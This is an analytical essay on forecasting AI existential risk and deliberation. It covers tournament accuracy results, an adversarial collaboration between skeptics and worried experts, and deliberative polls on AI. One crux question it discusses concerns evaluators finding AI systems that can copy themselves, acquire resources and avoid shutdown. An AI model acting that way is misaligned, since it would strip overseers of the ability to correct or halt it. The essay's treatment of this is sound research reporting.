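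Still, low engagement can't be the whole explanation, because the most active participants hardly changed their forecasts either. The 22 people in the institute's 2023 follow-up on AI spent 50 to 100 hours each and barely converged.

Participants may also have kept disagreeing because their general outlooks differed. Those who gave high chances of disaster from AI also tended to give high chances of disaster from engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks the world is fragile will probably keep a fairly high forecast for AI even after losing an argument about how fast language models improve, and someone who trusts institutions to cope will probably keep a low one. Debating one question at a time may never address these broader beliefs.

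The Unjournal, an organization that commissions public reviews of research, published two outside evaluations of the institute's report, *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). It later had the AI model Claude compare the report, the evaluators' suggestions and the 2025 journal article. That comparison, *Deep Analysis*, is unverified, so its account of the reviews deserves some caution. It lists concerns about dropouts, whether the experts were well chosen, and statistics that understate the uncertainty. A narrow interval around the superforecasters' 1% means that another group of superforecasters would probably have given a similar estimate, not that the real risk is close to 1%.

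The evaluators also asked whether people had anchored on the earlier forecasts the organizers showed them. One reader of the report counted seven previous estimates in the briefing material on AI, four of them exactly 5%. Anchoring could help explain why the experts ended up near 3%, but it explains the gap between the two groups poorly, because both saw the same material and a shared anchor should have pulled their forecasts together.

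According to *Deep Analysis*, Karger and colleagues now think they may have made a mistake by not keeping people anonymous after the first stage of the tournament, which they modeled partly on Delphi panels. People find it easier to change their minds when they have no public position to defend. This agrees with the experiment in which anonymous groups conformed less, but here anonymity would have the opposite effect, because it would free people to move toward a good argument. Identities may have been visible in only some teams, since the participant quoted earlier complained about anonymous usernames.

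### How the forecasts did by mid-2025

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and that difference could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

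Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The choice between superforecasters and experts, which people had argued over for months, mattered much less.

The tie covers some large misses. The table shows what probability each group gave to results that AI systems had actually reached.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
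| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so more. All four results depend on how fast AI was improving in general, so a person who misjudged that would miss on all four. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but treated as a single surprise, they favor the experts by something like 2.5 to 1. That is real evidence, though it would not justify ignoring the superforecasters.

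On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

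In all six cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They were closer to the truth on AI, where progress was fast, and further from it on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. A superforecaster persuaded by the experts would therefore have improved her forecasts about AI and worsened those about climate technology. This is a problem for the idea that generalists can simply learn from specialists. The specialists may have known more, but they may also have been more hopeful about their own fields, and in 2022 an outsider could not easily have told which. In each case both groups erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts couldn't have removed the error either.

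The institute had also hoped to use short-range scores to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and views on various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Skill and worry could still be related. Suppose the real correlation between forecasting skill and views on risk is 0.3, and scores on 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events or slow trends, correlate with skill at only 0.5. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.15, roughly the smallest that a sample of 169 people could distinguish from zero. Forecasting benchmark scores may also take a different skill from judging whether a government would control a dangerous system in time, which is closer to what the two sides disagreed about.

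More of the questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Others cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen and the share of people in rich countries who work or look for work.

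Nobody seems to have published a comparison of participants' first-stage and last-stage forecasts on the resolved questions, which would be needed to tell whether the debate itself made anyone more accurate. Karger gave the probable reason in 2024, when he said that getting people to forecast the 45 shorter-range questions at the start and then following up had not worked well, which he called a flaw of the project. The organizers reported final forecasts because participants answered more of the questions as the months went by. The one-standard-deviation gain from the median therefore came from combining the forecasts of people who had already talked, and it can't show whether talking helped. Even a full set of first forecasts would leave some doubt, because the tournament had no comparable group that forecast twice without discussion.

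Everyone did have to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, including the versions for 2030. But on the question of whether AI causes extinction by 2030, even a large change of mind could barely affect accuracy scores, because the probabilities were so low. The superforecasters put the chance at 0.0001%. If an argument persuaded someone to go from 0.01% to 0.0001%, and humanity survived, her Brier score would improve by 0.00000002.

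## Does adversarial collaboration bring opponents closer to each other or to the truth?

Several participants in the 2022 tournament complained that there had been hardly any debate. The next spring, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, more hours per person and adversarial collaboration, a method scientists had developed for long-running disputes in journals.

### Opponents who design the test together

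Scientists who disagree usually run their own experiments and criticize each other's in print. In an adversarial collaboration, they instead agree on the design of a test and publish the result together, so neither side can easily call the test unfair afterwards.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to promote the method. The 2001 paper that set out the protocol covered his disagreement with Ralph Hertwig about the conjunction effect, the tendency to judge two things together as more likely than one of them alone. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter. After reading about a politically active woman, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about whether people stop making this mistake when asked how many of 100 such women fit each description.

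Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked scientists what taking part was like. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. Most found the collaboration harder than their usual work. A majority thought the result was better than their other papers, and nobody thought it was worse. Twenty-seven would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions.

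Of the 29 respondents, 10 said that beliefs had shifted, 7 said they had not, and 12 gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said that the results favored the opponent, and 5 complained that their opponent's views had changed too little. Perhaps the losers didn't answer the survey or didn't think they had lost, or perhaps most projects had no clear loser. One arbiter who had overseen several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't called for it, because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

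The titles of published collaborations support the arbiter's view. Kahneman's 1998 paper on regret with Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec is subtitled "A debate and partial resolution". Bowes and colleagues tested whether rigid thinking is more common on the political right, at both extremes or equally on all sides, and titled their paper "The Answer Depends on the Question". Such results can show when each theory holds, but they rarely force a scientist to give up a theory.

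Agreeing on a test can also make it less decisive. Researchers in INTREPID, a collaboration on theories of consciousness, describe this problem in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*. Their theories try to explain rather different things, so an experiment usually tests one more directly than the others. Supporters of the other theories have to add assumptions to get any prediction, and they hold that prediction with little confidence. If it fails, they can blame the assumptions. A test that everyone accepts may therefore concern something that matters little to any of the theories.

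The survey probably makes adversarial collaboration look better than it is. Every respondent came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, and they described their own changes of mind from memory. Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark also promote the method and take part in it themselves. Adversarial collaboration can also take a lot of work. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help with a dispute over whether members of minority groups stand out to observers, and their paper, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, still has 18 authors.

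### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute adapted the method in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The opposing group was 11 AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the institute expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended most of this group.

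The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. Participants debated it on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. On the calls, they had to summarize each other's views and look for questions that might settle the dispute. Moderators ran about 35 calls.

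The skeptics put in a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the worried group. They also had a reading list on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with outside experts on the subject. If the skeptics had only needed to hear the arguments properly, this should have been enough to change their minds.

The collaboration barely brought the two groups closer together. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so by that measure they moved slightly away from their opponents.

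Few participants said that an opponent's argument had changed their mind. Half of the worried participants who changed their forecasts credited growing political and public attention to AI, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another worried participant, who went from 65% to 55%, credited the forum discussions, which had made it seem more plausible that AI could take control but leave people alive. A skeptic doubled a forecast after noticing that most other participants' forecasts were higher.

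Another skeptic, who had started at 0.000001%, estimated about a 50% chance of changing that forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. Anyone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, so the skeptic multiplied it by ten. The project had no group that forecast twice without arguing, so we can't tell how much of this small movement came from the collaboration.

### Why they still disagreed

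Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: that the sides had misunderstood each other, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they saw the world differently in ways that had little to do with AI.

After the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides. The worried group described the skeptics' case much as the skeptics did: extinction would take a long chain of failures, killing everyone is hard, the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical, and people have controlled dangerous technologies before. The skeptics said the best arguments for worry were the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of giving AI human values, and the commercial pressure on companies to be careless.

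Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against a misunderstanding in one place and strong evidence in another. Moderate seems right, because nobody asked participants whether the other side had described their views correctly, and some complained that it had not. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the worried group's list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

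That omission matters because it is close to the center of the dispute. One worried participant explained that skeptics multiply the chances of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group multiplies the chances of everything that must go right for it to survive. With five such steps, each with a 50% chance, the skeptic gets a 3% chance of extinction and the worried person gets a 3% chance of survival. Both calculations are correct, and more debate about any single step would leave the two almost as far apart.

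The two sides also trusted different kinds of evidence. Skeptics doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps could predict anything, and the worried group doubted that history was a good guide to something so new. Another reader of the institute's summary suggested that this difference may be due less to the people than to their positions. Skeptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before, whereas anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen.

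They agreed more about the distant future. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of the economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Some skeptics thought that the last few tasks would take very long to automate, or that robots would lag behind software.

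Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The skeptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. For the period before 2100, they gave 7.6% and 35%, so the two groups disagreed a good deal about timing. Thousand-year forecasts are mostly guesses, so the groups' near-agreement over that period isn't a reason to trust either number.

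### Looking for a crux

If the sides expected different things to happen by 2030, their forecasts should converge as they see what happens. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions, which participants spent about ten minutes each answering, then chose four for them to spend about an hour each on. For every question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an AI catastrophe if it did.

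The table shows the median answers to some of these questions. Before considering the questions, the median worried participant put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the median skeptic put it at 0.10%. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: worried | Chance it happens: skeptics | Risk if it happens: worried | Risk if it happens: skeptics |
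|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
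| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| The US government requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |

These are medians of different people's answers, so small departures from 25% and 0.10% mean little. The sides disagreed sharply about whether the US would require testing and whether its economy would grow rapidly, but neither answer would have changed the median forecast in either group.

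Of the questions due by 2030, the most informative one for each side was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. These people were AI safety researchers for the worried group and superforecasters for the skeptics. Most skeptics would not have changed their own estimates at all if the researchers had halved theirs. One said that the researchers thought very differently and had not been convincing so far, so a change in their views would not count for much.

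One longer-range question exposed disagreement among people on the same side. It asked whether a catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants said it would be more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no difference. Some thought such growth would be a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would be a sign that dangerous AI was close. People often argue about whether AI will cause explosive growth, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest spending more of that effort on what the growth would mean for risk. This result is useful even though nobody had to change their forecast.

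### The mathematics of a crux

A good crux must be reasonably likely to happen, and the answer must make a real difference to the forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues combine both in one number, the value of information. Call the catastrophe U and the crux C. A forecaster states P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), her forecast of the catastrophe if the crux happens. Her forecast if it does not happen follows from these:

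P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Suppose a forecaster's estimate is 25%, she gives the crux a 20% chance of happening, and she would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it did. If it doesn't happen, she must raise her estimate to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. If she stayed at 25% instead, she would be contradicting herself, because the average of the estimates she expects to hold later would be below 25%.

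The size of each change comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. If she now believes p, then KL(p‖q) is how much better she expects to score by saying p than by sticking to her old forecast, q. The value of information is the average of this gain over the two ways the crux can turn out:

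VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

With logarithms to base 10, the move from 25% to 6.2% is worth 0.0536 and the move to 29.7% is worth 0.0025. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244. The crux provides about 5% of that, although it has a one-in-five chance of cutting her forecast to a quarter of what it was.

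This was typical of the best questions in the project. Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants' own most informative cruxes had a median value of 5.3% of the maximum in the worried group and 9.5% among the skeptics. A crux has a value of zero if its answer would not change the participant's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a participant who put the risk at 3% and would have kept it there whether or not a wave of AI cyberattacks occurred.

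By the same arithmetic, a skeptic who gives a probability of 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, shows whether a crux would bring two people together. Their disagreement, D, is the divergence in both directions added up:

D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

If a and b are their forecasts now, a₁ and b₁ their forecasts if the crux happens, and a₀ and b₀ their forecasts if it doesn't, then

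VOD = D(a, b) − [w × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × D(a₀, b₀)]

Here w is a compromise between the chances the two people give the crux, calculated by converting both chances to odds, multiplying them and taking the square root. A positive result means the two people should end up closer together, and a negative one means further apart.

The METR question was the strongest crux by this measure. In 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a worried participant, it was expected to close more disagreement than any other question. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair, whose aliases are Yael and Blake.

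| | Yael (worried) | Blake (skeptic) | Gap in percentage points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk forecast now | 22.9% | 0.2% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it does not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Yael gives the crux a 31.5% chance and Blake gives it 15%, so w is 22.2%. The expected disagreement afterwards is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466, about 5% less than now. In percentage points, the expected gap falls from 22.7 to 21.7. They would move only slightly closer, and only if METR never found the alarming abilities. If it did, Yael's forecast would rise by almost eight points, Blake's would barely move, and they would be further apart than when they started.

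The formula also shows that a crux can reduce expected disagreement only if the two people already dispute how likely it is. Yael expects her forecast to stay at 22.9% on average, since 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9. The expected gap narrows only because w takes some account of Blake's doubts, which makes reassuring news more likely than Yael thinks. If they both gave the crux the same chance, the expected disagreement could never fall. D is a convex function, so the average of the two possible future disagreements is at least as large as the disagreement between the average forecasts, which are today's forecasts.

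### What the answers would change

The mathematics question in the table asked whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems still open in 2023. Under the rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers decides whether the AI supplied the key pieces of a solution.

The skeptics gave this a 20% chance and the worried group 10%, although the worried group usually gave higher chances to advances in AI. By the participants' own forecasts, the answer should make little difference to the dispute. The median worried participant expected to put the disputed risk at 20% if an AI solved such a problem and at about 24% if none did, while the median skeptic expected to put it at 0.12% and 0.10%.

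However, people may not change their forecasts as they say they will. In the project, the worried group thought that enacting several proposed US policies on AI would lower their forecasts only from about 23% to 20%. Yet during those same weeks, three of them lowered their forecasts because politicians and the public had started to take AI seriously, before any such policy existed. Only another survey of the same 22 people, after some of the cruxes are resolved, would show how much their forecasts change.

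The deadline for the METR question is the end of 2030, and the two sides may argue about the answer. The question resolves yes only if a group like METR concludes that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation. One skeptic pointed out that a model might barely meet the criteria without being able to harm anyone. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, thought one version of the criteria was much harder to meet than the others, because frontier models run on specialized hardware and moving one would take a team of human engineers.

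Even a clear yes would make some in the worried group more afraid, because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they expected, and would reassure others, because testers would have caught the abilities in time. The median skeptic's forecast would rise to 1%, ten times its starting value but still 24 points below the worried group's median.

### Better questions, but no evidence yet of better forecasts

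The project did produce sharper questions. Two groups that had argued about whether AI is dangerous ended up with dated, checkable events, a numerical forecast for each, and a good idea of which events would not change their views. It also showed that some popular arguments, such as those about near-term economic growth, were irrelevant for most participants. Organizers could learn a lot from an exercise like this about what experts actually disagree on.

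Adversarial collaboration has not been shown to make anyone's probabilities more accurate. The main question covers the period to 2100. Many of the cruxes will have answers by 2030, and those answers will show which side forecast better. But participants forecast most of the cruxes only once, in the middle of the project, so for those there are no estimates from before the debate to show whether it helped.

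In a few partial exceptions, participants first gave a ten-minute answer and later spent about an hour on much the same question. The worried group's median chance that METR would find the dangerous abilities fell from 40% to 25%, while the skeptics stayed at 1%. The worried group also lowered its estimate of the chance of two escalating disasters caused by AI from 9% to 5%. Its median forecast of an existential catastrophe if those disasters happened fell from 37% to 17%, and the disasters went from being a sign of greater danger to the group to being a sign of less.

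The skeptics had a similar reversal. After ten minutes' work, they gave a 15% chance that the US would put at least four of twelve proposed AI policies into practice by 2030. After an hour's, they gave a 50% chance to at least five of the twelve, a harder condition to meet. The worried group went from 65% to 36%, so the skeptics ended up with the higher forecast. Scoring both sets of answers after 2030 would be a small test of whether the extra thought and debate helped, though participants had also seen several more weeks of news before giving the second set.

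## Do deliberative polls move opinion toward what later proves true?

The people in the persuasion tournament and the adversarial collaboration knew their subject well and barely changed their minds. Members of the public usually know much less, and their opinions can shift by 30 percentage points in a weekend. James Fishkin's deliberative polls have produced some of the largest shifts on record. But he designed them to find out what an informed public would want, and very little of what they measure can be scored for accuracy.

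### How a deliberative poll works

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, which took place in Dallas in September 2019, before the presidential primaries. The research organization NORC recruited 526 registered voters from a panel that represents the US population. Before seeing any materials, the voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). They then received a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee of people with differing views had checked the briefing for balance.

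In Dallas, the organizers randomly assigned participants to groups of about 13, which stayed together for the long weekend. Moderators raised arguments from the briefing, asked for others and gave no hint of their own views. Each group agreed on questions for panels of competing experts and could also send questions to neutral fact checkers. At the end, participants privately answered the same questionnaire again. A control group of 844 voters answered it at about the same times, without a briefing or discussion.

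In a deliberative poll, as in the IDEA protocol, participants answer privately before and after a discussion and aren't asked to reach consensus. Moderators never call for a show of hands. Deliberative polls also have a control group, which the tests of IDEA lacked.

Fishkin and his colleagues bring people together because, in earlier polls that tested the parts separately, those who only received information hardly changed their opinions. Perhaps people need to talk through what they have read before they can use it. But the shift may also come from something less likely to improve accuracy, such as wanting to agree with pleasant new acquaintances.

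### What changed in Dallas, and for how long

Republicans and Democrats began sharply opposed on 26 of the 47 proposals. By the end of the weekend, their average ratings had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 (Fishkin, Bolotnyy et al., 2024, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*). The table gives average ratings for some of the proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after |
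|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Continue DACA, which protects people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 |
| Grant more visas for low-skilled workers | 7.3 → 8.2 | 4.5 → 6.4 |
| Send aid to Central America | 7.5 → 7.2 | 3.8 → 4.7 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The control group hardly changed, so the news that month can't explain a shift of this size. On the Green New Deal, though, the parties ended slightly further apart. Participants overall moved left on four of the five subjects and right on the economy.

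Most of these effects did not last. Ten months later, participants' policy views had largely returned to where they started, and Fishkin and colleagues found that the remaining differences from the control group seemed to disappear. Feelings toward the other party had also mostly reverted, according to PolicyEd. But participants who had taken little interest in politics were still more likely than similar people in the control group to vote and to know which party controlled each house of Congress.

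Fishkin and his colleagues argue that if the purpose is to consult the public, it doesn't matter if participants later return to their earlier opinions, because what counts is their judgment while the arguments are fresh. The same is true of forecasts, since an organizer only needs the second estimate to be good on the day she collects it. But reversion does make it harder to believe that participants had learned something solid, because people who have understood the solution to a logic puzzle don't usually go back to the wrong answer.

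No later event can show whether 4.7 was a better rating than 7.1 for admitting fewer refugees, because the answer depends on what people value as well as what they expect to happen. Someone may support aid to Central America because she thinks it will reduce violence there, and events could prove her wrong. But the questionnaire asked whether the US should send the aid, so it didn't record her prediction. If her rating rose from 4 to 7, her prediction may have become more or less accurate, or she may have come to care more about poor people abroad.

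### Boulder and Colorado Springs

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long doubted that deliberation improves opinions. In *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, he warns about group polarization, which he attributes to a lopsided supply of arguments and people's habit of comparing their views with those of the people around them.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met separately from groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

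Fishkin replies that a deliberative poll removes both causes Sunstein identifies. The briefing, the moderators and the opposing experts supply arguments from each side, random assignment mixes the groups, and confidential questionnaires mean that nobody has to display loyalty. He also thinks people reason more carefully when they expect to explain themselves to others who disagree. He argues that many partisans have never seriously considered the other side's case, so hearing it should move them toward the middle.

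The Dallas results support him. Even Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 averaged 6.5 afterward. Some of them would have moved inward anyway, since people at the end of a scale can't move any further out, but almost all the changes on immigration were also significant when compared with the control group's. Across 21 deliberative polls, 372 small groups moved toward the nearer extreme on only about 45% of the issues they discussed, and toward the middle slightly more often.

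The two findings are compatible because one concerns like-minded groups and the other concerns mixed groups with much more structure. Comparing them can't show which part of the structure matters most. An organizer whose experts all come from one research community still has reason to worry that her panel is more like the Boulder groups than the Dallas ones.

Neither finding measures accuracy, but when a question has a right answer, the direction of movement gives weak evidence about accuracy. If two groups move apart, at most one of them can be getting closer to the answer. If they move toward each other without crossing, at least one is getting closer, and both are if the answer lies between them. Mixed discussion is therefore safer for individual forecasts, though not necessarily for the combined forecast.

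### Facts and predictions in the forums on AI

Since 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run deliberative polls about AI with Meta, which makes its own chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports on one that asked how chatbots should behave. Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online in small groups. Software moderated the discussions by managing the speaking queue, prompting quiet people and stepping in when someone was rude. Another 1,108 people formed a control group.

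This forum is useful because its questionnaire covered preferences, facts and expectations about the future. The table gives the percentages before and after the event.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed chatbots using past conversations without telling the user | 42.6 → 56.9 | 49.4 → 62.1 | 36.2 → 47.2 | 35.7 → 51.8 |
| Knew what it means when a chatbot "hallucinates" (states false things as fact) | 25.3 → 32.7 | 39.5 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 45.5 | 34.0 → 49.6 |
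| Knew what kind of data language models train on | 22.9 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 41.3 | 12.9 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |
| Agreed that people will feel less lonely with chatbots | 48.4 → 48.5 | 31.3 → 38.9 | 43.6 → 54.2 | 39.9 → 45.6 |
| Agreed that more use of chatbots will lead students to lose the ability to think critically | 59.9 → 52.8 | 60.8 → 58.9 | 69.2 → 64.8 | 63.0 → 62.3 |

Participants clearly became more accurate on the factual questions. Some of the gain came from people who had previously answered "don't know" rather than given a wrong answer. The gains were also modest, considering that the briefing contained every answer. After the weekend, most participants in all four countries still didn't know what language models train on. In Brazil, the share who chose an accurate definition of how chatbots work fell from 38.2% to 36.5%.

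The last two rows are predictions, and in both, participants became more optimistic about AI, although none of the falls in worry about students was statistically significant. Nobody can score these answers, because the statements have no date and don't specify how to measure loneliness or critical thinking, and participants said whether they agreed instead of giving a probability. Knowing what a hallucination is doesn't help much in predicting whether chatbots will make people less lonely, so the factual gains are weak evidence that the predictions improved.

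The control group is less helpful here than in Dallas. The organizers assigned people who had expressed interest to the forum or to the control group, but only 39% of those invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group finished, so the two groups were no longer strictly comparable. Before the event, the German participants already differed significantly from the German controls on 13 of 36 proposals, though the gaps were mostly small. The report also uses its control group mainly to check opinions about the proposals, not the predictions.

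The series continued in 2024 with a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes another forum, which Meta held in November 2025 with Microsoft, PayPal and other companies, and which included 503 people in India and the United States. All of these forums asked how AI systems should behave, so companies that want to know what AI will do would need to ask different questions.

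### An evening about extinction

The audience at a public event at Harvard in March 2026 was asked for something like a forecast. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The event was not a deliberative poll, since the audience chose to come, nobody met in small groups, and no opposing expert spoke.

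Eighty-nine people completed a survey both before and after. It asked for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the people who knew least about the subject changed their answers most.

| How much people had heard of the arguments | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
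|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have moved most because they had the most to learn. They may also have been the least able to spot weaknesses in a practiced speaker's argument. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with Kestin's counterarguments, but only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so there is little change to explain.

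In the first survey, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk arrived with about the same estimates as people who had heard little. If hearing the arguments raised estimates permanently, the first group should have arrived with higher ones. Perhaps the effect fades, as it did after Dallas, or perhaps people who keep reading also find good counterarguments. Either way, the newcomers' increase might not last through a few months of further reading. This is only a guess, because newcomers who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than other people who have heard little. Kestin and Soares report no control group or later survey that could settle it.

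The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. Kestin and Soares take the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. That is plausible, but the Zurich students who saw each other's guesses also grew more confident, and they were no more accurate as a group.

After Meta's forum, more people in all four countries thought AI had a positive impact, while after Soares's talk the audience was more afraid of it. The questions were different, so both shifts could have made opinion more accurate. But each audience moved toward the view one would expect from Meta, which helped run the forum, or from Soares, and might have done so even if that view was wrong.

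### What a scored poll would need

No published deliberative poll seems to have compared its participants' predictions with what later happened. That would require questions with a date and a source for the answer, and each participant would have to give a probability or a number privately before and after deliberating. Predictions about a policy's effects would also have to be conditional on its adoption, since they can be scored only if the policy takes effect.

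The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 poll on regulating AI would have been a good opportunity to ask participants for forecasts. According to *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions. Organizers could have asked them how many complaints the state would receive in the law's first year, if it took effect by a certain date. They would need several dozen such questions, because even the 38 resolved questions from the persuasion tournament were too few to distinguish the groups clearly.

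Deliberation might make forecasts more accurate because a good briefing could correct a mistake that most of the public shares, which averaging can't do. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and the public's average forecast is 40%. The expected Brier score of that forecast is 0.36 on the 0-to-2 scale. If deliberation brought the average down to 20%, the expected score would be 0.20, close to the best possible expected score of 0.18. A third group that only read the briefing would show whether the discussion had added anything.

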